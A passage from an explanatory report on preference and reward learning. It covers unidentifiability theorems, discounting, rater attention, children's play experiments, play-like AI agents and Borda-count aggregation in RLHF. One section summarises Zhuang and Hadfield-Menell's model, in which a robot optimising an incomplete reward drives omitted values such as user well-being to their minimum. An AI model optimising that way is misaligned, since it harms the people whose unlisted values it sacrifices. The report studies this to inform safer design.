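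The planner in the proof looks like a cheat, and the obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the thing in question. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that fit can apply one to the other and get the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum, because a few extra instructions are enough to build them from the policy:

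- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the policy regardless. The pianist wants nothing and simply does what she does.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. She wants to do exactly what she does, wrong notes included, and never makes a mistake.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option.

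The signs can be reversed in sensible pairs of planner and reward too. If the reward becomes its negative and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a person's reward from its exact opposite. Counting running time as well as program length does not make the method work either.

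Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible pair has to specify how biased a person is in every situation, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures judge such things differently, and so does the same person on different occasions. This shows that the sensible pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the shortest program for the behaviour, which the argument requires. If wants and imperfect planning produced the behaviour, the sensible pair might be that program. Similar reasoning would suggest that simplicity cannot help physicists find laws of nature, since a "law" that merely lists every event fits too. The conjecture is therefore doubtful, but the problem with signs is serious even without it,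 because simplicity cannot distinguish loving Schubert from hating him.

To choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well, the observer has to assume something about what people tend to want or what mistakes they tend to make. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and the observer cannot get them from observation alone. People share many of these assumptions, which is why the pianist's friends would mostly agree that she likes playing. Noisy rationality is one such assumption.

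Another approach is to examine the person's internal reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She might want to win and have judged from her cards that she probably would, or she might want to flatter Bob and have judged from his confidence that she would probably lose. Both algorithms produce the same call, but somebody who could read Alice's algorithm could tell what she wanted. This works only if the reader knows what each variable stands for, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

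### Three explanations of the same evenings

The following explanations are less absurd, and each fits the pianist's habit of playing three evenings out of four.

| Explanation | Reward | Planner | If she learned that nobody would ever hear her | If someone offered her £50 to skip an evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She loves music | Playing, sleep, money | Chooses better options more often, with random errors | Keeps playing | Usually refuses |
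| She wants status and plans badly | Admiration, sleep, money | Overestimates how much admiration her practice will bring | Stops | May refuse, if she still expects an audience |
| She has no goal in playing and follows a habit | Sleep, money | Repeats what she did the evening before | Keeps playing | Usually accepts, because the offer interrupts the routine |

Her closed windows count somewhat against the status explanation, but a bad planner may practise alone for a recital that will never happen. Telling her that there will be no recital would be more informative. Moving the piano out of the house would help separate love from habit, since a music lover would look for another piano. Offering her money to skip an evening's playing would also measure how much she cares. If she refuses £50 and accepts £80, the evening's playing is worth something in between to her, and the observer can compare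 that with what she would accept to lose an hour's sleep.

Suppose the observer starts by giving each explanation a probability of one third. A thousand ordinary evenings leave these probabilities unchanged, because all three explanations predict those evenings equally well. Suppose also that a music lover would refuse the £50 nine times in ten, a status seeker five times in ten and a creature of habit once in ten. One refusal changes the probabilities to 60%, 33% and 7%, and a second changes them to 76%, 23% and 1%. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues similarly for intervening when people use AI systems, because a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in a rescaled one.

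The refusal rates are assumptions, and the tests work only because the observer has limited what each planner can do. Without those limits, a defender of the habit explanation could say that turning down money is another of her habits, and a defender of the status explanation could say that she finds such offers undignified.

### Whether byproduct values are harder to recover

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies equally to all rewards. The proof and the three absurd pairs of planner and reward would be the same if the behaviour were feeding a baby at night. If preference learning recovers a love of music less well than a value that serves a function, the difference must therefore come from the assumptions that engineers add.

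One such assumption is the list of features. An engineer building a robot to tidy a house will probably leave music off it, so the learned reward has to explain the pianist's evenings using only the features on the list. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when the state leaves something out, the reward can absorb people's beliefs and constraints instead.

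Leaving a value off the feature list can also distort what the system learns about the values on it. In maximum-entropy IRL, a common version of the method, the algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's average for each feature matches the average in the data. Suppose the only feature is hours of sleep, and playing means one hour less sleep for the pianist. If she goes to bed early on one evening in four and plays on the other three, the weight on an hour's sleep has to be log(1/3), or about −1.1. The system has learned that she dislikes sleep, and an assistant that acted on this might keep her awake. The same would happen to a parent who gets up for a crying baby if the list left out babies. A household robot's list is more likely to include parents' needs, but that is because they bear on its job.

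Priors can also favour familiar, useful goals. Suppose an engineer considers status ten times as likely as love of music to be the reason for an hour's practice. With the refusal rates above, each refusal of £50 is 1.8 times as likely from a music lover as from a status seeker, so it takes four refusals to cancel the prior. Evenings of practice without such an offer never cancel it. Such a prior therefore most hinders the recovery of values that people seldom have to defend against a tempting alternative, such as a love of singing, since many people are never offered money to stop.

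Preference learning can also make the opposite error and mistake a means for an end. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that models this person as enjoying boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions correctly. A system that identifies the goal but gets some details wrong may predict fewer. By the same reasoning, a professional musician who practises scales to earn a living could appear to value scales for their own sake.

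Even a small mistake of this kind can matter. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a mistaken reward function assigns a small reward to a state that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. Reaching the real goal brings a large reward but is followed by a long period with little reward, so the best policy under the mistaken function is to stay at the intermediate step permanently.

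Under noisy rationality, a system can learn that someone values a pleasure with no visible benefit if its feature list includes that pleasure. Suppose a woman gives up an hour's sleep to play the piano on 75% of evenings, and the system values that hour at 1.1. If it has no feature for music, it must treat playing as the worse option and her choice as a mistake. But noisy rationality never gives the worse of two options more than a 50% chance, so the closest fit to her behaviour is β = 0, at which her choices reveal nothing about what she wants. If the system has a feature for music and β is 1, the same choices imply that playing is worth 2.2 to her, 1.1 more than the lost sleep. The estimate would be higher if she gave up more sleep to play equally often.

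People also make systematic mistakes, which can look like indifference under a model of noisy rationality. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last. After six days of delay, a model that treated her errors as random gave a very high probability that she did not care about the paper. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to the immediate future, never gave this a high probability. The first model would make the same error about somebody who keeps meaning to take up the piano or somebody who keeps putting off a visit to the doctor.

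Preference learning can also misjudge values that people want to act on only now and then. If a woman likes to play music one evening a week, the formula makes playing worth about 1.8 less than going to bed, and an assistant that maximises this reward would send her to bed every night. Including the time since she last played in the state fixes this. Hunger follows the same pattern, but an engineer is more likely to think of including the time since the last meal. This is probably the most plausible purely theoretical reason to expect music to be at a disadvantage, and it still depends on a missing feature.

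### Ambiguity that remains when the planner is known

Suppose the engineer has somehow found the right planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that expert behaviour still determines the reward only up to a potential, which is a number attached to each state. One can change the reward like this without changing the behaviour:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

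Here a is the action, s and s′ are the states before and after it, Φ is the potential, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward is worth if it comes one step later. Suppose a player is learning a piece with ten bars, and ignore discounting. One reward gives 10 points for finishing the piece. Another gives 1 point for each bar learned and nothing for finishing, and takes the points back if the player gives up. Both lead to the same behaviour, so we cannot tell from that behaviour whether the player is rewarded for the progress or for the result.

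Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, showed that even infinite data leaves some ambiguity about the reward, whether the data are demonstrations or comparisons between courses of behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for the usual models of behaviour this ambiguity is harmless while the assistant stays in the environment where it learned the reward. In a new environment where actions have different consequences, the learned reward is not guaranteed to lead to good behaviour.

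For example, the pianist currently has to press the keys to hear Schubert in her living room, so a reward for pressing the keys and a reward for the sound fit her behaviour equally well. If somebody installs a machine that plays the piano better than she does, the assistant should switch it on under the reward for sound, but let her play under the reward for pressing the keys. An assistant could easily choose the wrong reward with music and games, where people often value the activity itself, but also with a father who likes to cook for his children.

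Skalse and Abate also asked what happens when the assumed model of behaviour is slightly wrong. If the model is noisy rationality and only β is wrong, the learned reward still ranks policies correctly. If people's errors follow some other pattern but the best action is still the most likely one in every situation, the learned reward at least has the right best policies. But no standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about the effects of actions. A tiny error in either can leave the learned reward about 0.5 from the true one, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance between two rewards.

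The discount factor, γ, helps determine whether the system interprets practice as a means or an end. Suppose the pianist practises for thirty evenings before a concert worth 100 points to her, and loses sleep worth 1 point each evening. If γ is 0.99 per day, the concert is worth 74 points on the first evening and the lost sleep totals 26, so the concert explains the practice. If γ is 0.9, the concert is worth only 4.2 points and the lost sleep totals 9.6, so the system has to infer that she enjoys practising. The system can therefore miss a love of playing if the γ it assumes is too high, or infer one that doesn't exist if it is too low.

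Skalse and Abate's negative results concern the worst case, so typical errors may be smaller. For instance, their theorem about small inaccuracies in the observed behaviour relies on rewards that are close to zero everywhere, which they consider unlikely in practice. However, *Misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse's summary of an earlier paper on the subject, reports that restricting the possible rewards or building in prior knowledge makes little difference to the main findings.

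Observing people in more varied environments helps with some of this. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that if the environments' dynamics differ enough, the learned reward will transfer, even if part of it stays unknown. This guarantee still requires a correct planner, and a good fit to behaviour does not show that the planner is correct. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), maximum-entropy IRL can find a reward that explains any policy giving every action a nonzero probability, but that reward may not be the person's own.

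An amateur's values are harder still to infer, because she is learning as she goes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers an observer who assumes only that a learner's average regret shrinks towards zero. In general, such an observer can find out which action she prefers in each situation but not how much she prefers it. The observer might learn that she prefers the piano to bed but not how much sleep she would give up for it, and so could not tell whether it was underweighting the piano.

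### Merits that raters do not notice

Comparisons have a similar problem, which Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, traces to raters' limited attention. In Xing's model the log-odds of choosing one answer over another are

d + a · Δ

where Δ is the difference in value that the rater would see after careful thought, a is how much attention the rater pays to it, and d is a default leaning, such as a liking for familiar formats. The Bradley-Terry model treats the whole sum as a difference in value.

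Suppose a poem is 3 points better than its rival, but raters notice this only on a second reading. If they have no default leaning, they choose the better poem 95% of the time with full attention (a = 1) and 57% of the time with a tenth of that attention. In the second case, the reward model learns a gap of only 0.3. Xing calls such a comparison "hard because hidden", as opposed to hard because the answers are close in value. Raters can also split evenly because they disagree with one another, which is a separate problem.

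More votes do not solve this, because for any set of values and any levels of attention, some set of default leanings fits the votes exactly. Xing proves this result, which is a counterpart to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Other evidence can help. Xing uses data from a perceptual task to show that response times and eye movements carry information that the choices lack. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) adds attention to inverse reinforcement learning, so that the planner can have particular biases and not just random noise.

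Xing is mainly concerned with subtle errors and safety problems, which have obvious practical importance and are as easy to miss as a good line of verse. Inattention therefore hurts poems more than other answers only if raters skim poems more, or if a larger share of a poem's merit is easy to miss.

### When the reward leaves something out

A missing value may do little harm while a system is only learning, but the danger grows when the system starts to optimise. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose reward includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, but all of them draw on limited resources, and each has a minimum level. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the robot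 could still increase its reward by shifting resources from an omitted attribute to a rewarded one.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the robot's reward includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the robot ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. Compared with the best balance, this raises the robot's score from 10 to 14.1 and lowers the designer's total from 20 to 14.1.

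Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that reaching the minimum isn't always a disaster. They prove that optimisation eventually makes the person worse off than any given level if two further conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad for the person, as tends to happen when each extra unit of something brings less benefit for the resources it uses. Second, the minimum of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough. For the pianist's music, the minimum is a life without playing. That could be a serious but limited loss to her, and for someone who barely cares about the piano, the extra sleep might be worth it. A pleasure that uses no shared resources, such as humming in the shower, lies outside the model, and the robot has no reason to reduce it. The model applies equally to values with an obvious function, so a reward that left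 out children's safety would put that at risk too.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two ways to limit the harm. In the first, the robot keeps every attribute its reward omits at its present level. If the reward values the other attributes as the person does, any gain in the robot's score is a real gain for her, but the robot has to protect things nobody has told it about. In the second, the person keeps revising the reward. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, she can name the attributes that matter most to her at the moment, let it work for a while, and then name them again. Each round leaves her better off until the attributes that matter most are equally pressing. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible outcome in the model.

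The penalty in RLHF for drifting from the starting model offers weaker protection, because it discourages all large changes, including those to qualities the reward model doesn't measure.

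## Experiments on play and choices that look like mistakes

Noisy rationality treats a needlessly hard way of reaching a goal as an error, but people at play choose such ways on purpose. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) repeats the example of a man who set out to park in every space of a particular supermarket's car park. An observer who assumed that he only wanted groceries would see him drive past empty spaces near the entrance and conclude that he was bad at choosing a space.

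### Three experiments with young children

Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, tested whether children spend unnecessary time or effort when they play, and whether they use this to recognise play in others. In Experiment 1, 24 children aged three to six watched three stories on a laptop. Each story had two characters with the same job, and the experimenter explained that one would do what they were supposed to do and the other would play. In one story, one character picked up firewood from the ground while the other jumped for sticks in a tree. In another, one character in a lift had pressed one button and the other had pressed fifteen.

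Fourteen of the children said in all three stories that the inefficient character was the one playing. If the children had been guessing, about three would have done so. Another nine chose the inefficient character in two of the three stories. Chu and Schulz acknowledge that this is only suggestive. The inefficient actions were more eye-catching, the experimenter in the room knew the expected answers, and children asked to pick out somebody "naughty" might have chosen the same characters.

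Experiment 2 looked at what 38 children aged four and five would do themselves. In one room, a cup of pencils stood on a low desk, and more pencils hung on a wall picture of a vine, the highest reachable only by jumping. In the other room, a box of stickers lay at the centre of a spiral of coloured dots on the carpet. Each child did one task in each room. In one task, the experimenter asked for help getting the object. In the other, she said she had paperwork to do and suggested that the child play a game to get it. Half the children did the play task first.

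When the experimenter asked for help, 7 of the 38 children did it the harder way, by taking a pencil from the wall or by going to the stickers with a detour or a hop. When she suggested a game, 25 did. Some children added difficulties, such as walking the spiral backwards or going round it five times. All 13 children who went for a wall pencil during the game reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who took a roundabout way to the stickers kept within a footstep of the spiral. The twelfth strayed for a few steps, then came back and completed two full rounds. Chu and Schulz call this conditional efficiency, because the children pursued an odd goal by a sensible route.

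In Experiment 3, children searched for something that could be in a small place or a large one. They looked either for a ball, which was in a single drawer or in one of twelve, or for a music button, which was on a toy with two buttons or on one with eight. If the ball is equally likely to be in either place, a child who starts with the single drawer opens 4.25 drawers on average, and one who starts with the twelve opens 9.75. At first, the children had a practical reason of their own to search, such as wanting a ball to roll down a ramp. They then chose where to play hide-and-seek.

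Of 40 four- and five-year-olds, 9 started with the larger place when they needed the object, and 24 chose it for the game. In a replication with 40 more, the numbers were 10 and 30. Most of the children who chose the larger place for the game still said that the smaller one would be easier if they "really wanted" to find the target, so they had not misjudged the difficulty. The 29 three-year-olds in the replication mostly chose the larger place in both situations, and most could not say which search was easier.

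All the children came from one American museum, and the samples were small. When Experiment 2's stickers and pencils were analyzed separately, the difference between helping and playing was significant for the stickers (none of 19 children against 12 of 19) but not for the pencils (7 of 19 against 13 of 19). The coding may have obscured a difference for the pencils, since it counted taking any pencil from the wall as extra effort, although the lowest were within easy reach. The experimenter also told the children to play, so the results may partly reflect what they think "play" means. Chu and Schulz doubt this, and expect that children told to do anything they liked would have played in richer ways that are harder to code.

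The two requests also differ in time pressure. An adult who needs a pencil is waiting for it, while an adult busy with paperwork leaves the child with time to fill, so a detour is less of a drawback during play. This could explain why children cared less about speed, but it doesn't explain why most of them preferred the longer way.

### The same choices as a reward-learning problem

Chu and Schulz did not fit a reward to their data, so the calculation below is this report's own illustration. It uses their counts for four- and five-year-olds and treats every choice as between a direct option and a less efficient one. With β set at 1, the log odds of choosing the less efficient option can be read as its reward minus the reward of the direct one.

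| | Costly choices for a purpose | Costly choices at play | Log odds for a purpose | Log odds at play | Log odds if pooled | Extra reward for the costly option at play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | 7 of 38 | 25 of 38 | −1.49 | +0.65 | −0.32 | 2.14 |
| Experiment 3, original | 9 of 40 | 24 of 40 | −1.24 | +0.41 | −0.35 | 1.64 |
| Experiment 3, replication | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 | −1.10 | +1.10 | 0 | 2.20 |

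If the learner's feature list contains only the object and the effort of getting it, the spiral must have the lower reward, because it leads to the same stickers with more walking. No value of β can then give the spiral more than a 50% chance of being chosen, but the children at play took the way that required more effort 66% of the time.

Pooling the two situations hides this conflict. In Experiment 2, the children chose the harder way in 32 of 76 cases, which gives log odds of −0.32. If the direct way is better by 1.49, as it appeared to be when the children were helping, β is about 0.21. This implies that the children always wanted the object and pursued it with about a fifth of the rationality they showed when helping. In the replication of Experiment 3, the choices in the two situations cancel exactly, so β is zero. The learner has treated play as noise, and an assistant that acted on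 this estimate would hand the child the box of stickers.

Adding a reward for the detour during play fixes the problem. In Experiment 2 the reward has to be 2.14, which offsets the detour's penalty of 1.49 and leaves a net reward of 0.65. The 2.14 is an average over two rather different tasks. The pencils alone give 1.31, and the stickers alone give no finite number, because no child took a detour to them when helping.

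The difference between the situations could also arise without an extra reward, if children at play choose at random. The counts in Experiment 2 are only modest evidence against this. They are about seven times as probable if the detour has its own reward as they are if each child tossed a coin, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of inefficient choices at play runs from 50% to 79%. The replication of Experiment 3 provides stronger evidence, with a ratio of nearly 190. The children's paths are better evidence still, because the children followed the spiral almost exactly, whereas random errors would have made them wander and cut corners. A learner that records whole paths is therefore much more likely to detect play than one that records only whether somebody was efficient.

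### Goals that people make up

If the result of Experiment 1 holds, young children treat inefficiency as a clue that somebody is playing. That would mean a learner can infer play from inefficiency, but it has to allow for goals that people choose for themselves.

Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) extended a model of this kind in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, which studied how people interpret everyday acts such as two people biting from the same burrito. The usual model explains the act by how much the pair want the food and how much effort each option takes. The extended model adds a penalty for social discomfort, which shrinks as a relationship becomes more intimate. An observer can then infer from the shared burrito that the two are probably close. In six experiments with 1,554 participants, the extended model captured people's judgments about desires, surroundings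 and relationships. A reward for self-chosen difficulty would be a similar addition.

The learner would also have to compare situations instead of pooling them. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this idea to separate what agents want for themselves from their concern for others. They find that observing the agents in different groups can reliably identify both. A learner could compare a child's helping and playing in the same way, but outside a laboratory it would not be told which the child was doing.

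Another option is to drop the assumption that people are trying to optimise anything. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a system on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learns what each kind of behaviour indicates. Such a system could learn that hopping usually means play, but only if the examples included play.

As with the pianist's music, the problem is the missing feature, whether or not the behaviour has an evolutionary function. If the children had walked round the edge of the room to avoid a dog, and the feature list left out dogs, their caution would also look like noise.

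Play poses a special difficulty, however, because its goals are so varied. Davidson and colleagues asked adults to invent single-player games in a virtual child's bedroom and translated 98 of the games into short computer programs that award points. Five structures, mostly for throwing balls at targets, accounted for nearly half of everything in the programs. But 63 of the 126 structures they counted appeared only once. An engineer who listed the common structures in advance would miss the rare ones.

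This variety may come partly from lack of use. Someone who needs a pencil has only so many sensible ways to get it, but someone who is playing can set almost any condition. The relevant lack is of personal use, not evolutionary function, and its effect is indirect because it makes goals harder to list. For many players, chess has no more personal use than an invented game, but its rules are public, so an engineer can easily add winning to the list.

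Chu (2023) reports in *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism* that adults and children also stuck with goals they had chosen even when less demanding alternatives were available. A preference learner whose model has no term for this persistence would count each refusal to switch as another mistake.

### A model of how people choose goals

*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) offers a mathematical account of where such goals might come from. A subjective function is a rule by which an agent chooses what to pursue, and it depends on the agent's own state, including its expectations. At the model's upper level, the agent picks a goal g, which sets the reward R_g to 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else. At the lower level, it pursues that goal efficiently, as the children did with the spiral.

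Gershman's proposed rule is to pick goals that will turn out better than expected. Let V_g(s) be the discounted reward that the agent would really collect from state s while pursuing g, and let V̂_g(s) be its own estimate of that amount. At each step t, the prediction error is

δ_t = R_g(s_t) + γ · V̂_g(s_{t+1}) − V̂_g(s_t)

This is positive when events go better than the agent expected. The expected prediction error adds up these errors, with later ones discounted:

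U_g(s) = E[δ_0 + γ · δ_1 + γ² · δ_2 + …] = V_g(s) − V̂_g(s)

Every estimate after the first appears in the sum twice, once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the rewards and the starting estimate are left. This assumes that the estimates stay fixed, or change slowly, while the agent adds up the errors.

Suppose a girl correctly values walking straight to the stickers at 0.95. The expected prediction error is zero, so this goal doesn't appeal to her. An impossible leap also has an expected prediction error of zero, because she correctly expects to fail. Following the spiral without a slip is worth 0.8 to her, but she has never tried it and estimates 0.3, so its expected prediction error is 0.5 and she chooses it. After a few rounds her estimate reaches 0.8 and the goal no longer appeals to her.

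Gershman also gives a mixed version, in which a weight α between 0 and 1 sets how much ordinary value counts:

α · V_g(s) + (1 − α) · U_g(s) = V_g(s) − (1 − α) · V̂_g(s)

When α is 0.5, the girl at first scores the spiral at 0.65 and the straight walk at 0.475. Once she has mastered the spiral, its score falls to 0.4, so she goes straight to the stickers.

The model fits some findings in psychology. In a gambling task, people's moment-to-moment happiness followed their recent prediction errors. People also tend to prefer tasks at which they are improving. But Gershman reports no new experiment and says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm. One obstacle is that the girl has to foresee that she will beat her own estimate. To do that, she needs a forecast of her improvement that is separate from V̂, and the formula doesn't provide one.

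Gershman also explains the children's behaviour differently from Chu and Schulz. He thinks jumping for a pencil appeals to children because the outcome is uncertain and teaches them how well they can jump. Chu and Schulz doubt that rewards tied to learning are enough to explain such play, and suggest that children enjoy inventing problems and thinking about them, whether or not they learn anything. The child who went round the spiral five times fits their suggestion a little better, unless she was still learning something in the later rounds.

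An IRL method built on Gershman's model would have to infer which goals a person considered, how well she could do at each, how well she thought she could do, and her value of α. Data on past attempts would help, because someone who has just failed at something probably thinks her chances are low. The method would also have to follow her over time, since the model predicts that interest fades with mastery. That prediction fits a pianist who drops each piece as soon as she can play it, but not one who has played the same Schubert sonata comfortably for twenty years. A method that relied mainly on prediction error would underweight the second pianist's pleasure in the sonata.

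The hardest requirement is a limit on what counts as a goal. Every path is the most efficient way of following that path, so a learner with no limit could interpret any stumble as a deliberate move in a private game. Davidson and colleagues suggest using their game programs as a prior for inferring people's goals, though they have not yet built such a system. A prior that favoured short programs would help. "Follow the dots" is a short program, while a description of a random wander has to specify every turn, so the learner would infer that following the spiral was a goal and treat the wander as noise.

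### Play-like activity in artificial agents

Gershman's model implies that play should make a player more capable. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with AI agents. They connected a coding assistant, Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Thirteen copies ran separately for thirty hours each with no assigned task. Each agent's island and working context reset every hour, but it kept its written notes. Whenever an agent stopped, an automatic message asked it to continue doing whatever it wanted.

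The agents stacked towers, climbed hills, bowled the rock at cubes and laid out pictures on the ground. One surrounded a monument with eight cubes and set out to hop round the whole circle without touching the ground. Cloos and colleagues argue that such activities share four features with play: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals pursued for their own sake. A file in the main runs described the agents as curious and easily bored, but five agents without it took up a similar range of activities. Agents built on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had the file but did much less.

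Cloos and colleagues then gave the thirteen agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with thirteen fresh copies. The experienced agents did better on three of the tasks. For instance, they put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the fresh copies. The two groups did about equally well on the fourth task, which was to build the tallest tower.

The underlying model had not changed, so the improvement had to come from the notes. When the researchers deleted every mention of breaking the rock to make more cubes from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks stayed the same. Notes could also hurt performance. Another agent had recorded that throwing blocks into place worked better than stacking them, and it built taller towers after the researchers erased this.

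The experiment shows that undirected activity can produce useful skills, including a way of throwing mid-jump that the island's designers did not know was possible. It doesn't show that playfulness was responsible, because the fresh copies had no experience of the island. A stricter comparison would give other agents thirty hours of set exercises or systematic exploration.

The experiment is even weaker evidence about why people play. The agents run on a model trained on human writing, which is full of games, and nobody selected them because their ancestors played. Even a proven benefit would be what Gould and Vrba call an effect, and would not show whether natural selection shaped human play for that purpose. The benefit also depended on what each agent did. One spent most of its thirty hours arranging cubes into anchors, butterflies and sailboats, noted that climbing was a dead end, and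 never got onto a raised platform in the later tests.

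## Theory of what is lost when many people's choices become one score

A chatbot's reward model may learn from hundreds of raters, but it gives each answer only one score. If the raters have different tastes, that score has to represent them all.

### How a reward model counts votes

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is an example, because engineers usually pool everyone's choices anonymously. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that in effect scores each option by its average share of the vote against the other options.

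The reason is that training stops when no change to an option's score would reduce the penalty. For option a, leaving out a small correction term, this happens when

Σ P(a over b) = Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b))), with both sums running over the other options b

The left side is how often raters chose a, and the right side is how often its score predicts they would. A higher score always predicts more wins, so the scores must rank the options in the same order as their win rates. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair is equally likely to come up.

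Suppose raters compare three styles of writing. Sixty percent like polished best, then rough, then plain. The other 40% like rough best, then plain, then polished. Polished gets 60% of the vote against each rival. Rough gets 40% against polished and 100% against plain, an average of 70%, so the reward model scores rough highest. If the engineers leave out the plain style, polished comes first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that this kind of scoring, called a Borda count, can pass over an option that beats every other head to head. It also gives raters a reason to lie. If the raters who like polished best pretended to like rough least, rough's average would fall to 40% and polished would win. The result also depends on how engineers collect the data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF follows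 majorities when a single rater labels each pair.

The Borda count largely ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda count equals its average percentile in the raters' individual rankings. As in a single comparison, a slight preference for a rough poem counts as much as a passionate one. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. If 80% of users each lose 1 point from seeing this information and 20% each gain 20, showing it produces an average gain of 3.2 points, but users would vote four to one against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that discounting extreme preferences can be an advantage, since it would be dangerous to let a few fanatics decide.

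Average benefit is the usual standard of comparison because of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) restates. Under the theorem, social value must be the sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both satisfy standard axioms of rational choice, and society treats everyone alike and is indifferent whenever all individuals are. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, however many it has. The ranking can be recovered if people's disagreement follows the same random pattern for every option. Art is unlikely to meet this condition, because some works divide people much more than others.

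These results assume that each rater always chooses the option she values more. Real raters are less consistent, so their votes partly reflect how strongly they feel. Suppose the 60% prefer polished by 1 point and the 40% prefer rough by 3. Under noisy rationality, the first group chooses polished 73% of the time and the second chooses rough 95% of the time, so rough wins with 54% of the votes. But this effect soon reaches a limit. If the second group preferred rough by 30 points, rough's share would rise only to 56%.

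### A rough style and a factual error

Suppose there are only two styles, and each rater chooses consistently. If 60% of raters prefer the polished style and 40% prefer the rough one, the Bradley-Terry model gives them a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. If 95% of raters prefer a correct answer to one with a factual error, the gap is ln(19), or about 2.94. If the language model produces both options equally often before RLHF, the less popular option's share afterward is 1 / (1 + exp(gap/β)), where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

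| β | Share of outputs in the rough style | Share of outputs with the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 19% |
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 0.00004% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | less than one in a trillion |

At β = 1 the outputs match the votes, and at lower values they exaggerate the majority's share. Setting β at 0.5 would nearly eliminate this error and keep much of the rough style. But raters miss subtler errors. If only 70% of them rejected the mistaken answer, it would still make up 16% of outputs at β = 0.5, so engineers have a reason to set β lower.

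Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". With no penalty, the model always produces the response that the majority prefers, even if the majority is only 51%. This happens even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so better reward modelling would not prevent it.

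The calculation does not depend on whether a preference serves a function. If 60% of parents wanted a chatbot to comfort a child whose dog had died and 40% wanted it to tell the child the plain truth, the numbers would be the same. A tune that 95% of listeners preferred to its rival would have the same lead as the correct answer.

Whether 1.7% is too little depends on facts that the score leaves out. The gap would also be 0.41 if every rater slightly preferred polished and chose it 60% of the time, and then nobody would lose much. Even when 40% firmly prefer rough, a chatbot that must give one answer without knowing who is asking may do best with a low share of rough answers. If both groups feel equally strongly, always writing in the polished style pleases 60% of users, while matching the votes by using it 60% of the time pleases only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The loss is clearer when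 people could have had different answers. A chatbot that offered one draft in each style would please everyone, but one trained at β = 0.1 would nearly always offer two polished drafts.

### Whether people agree less about taste

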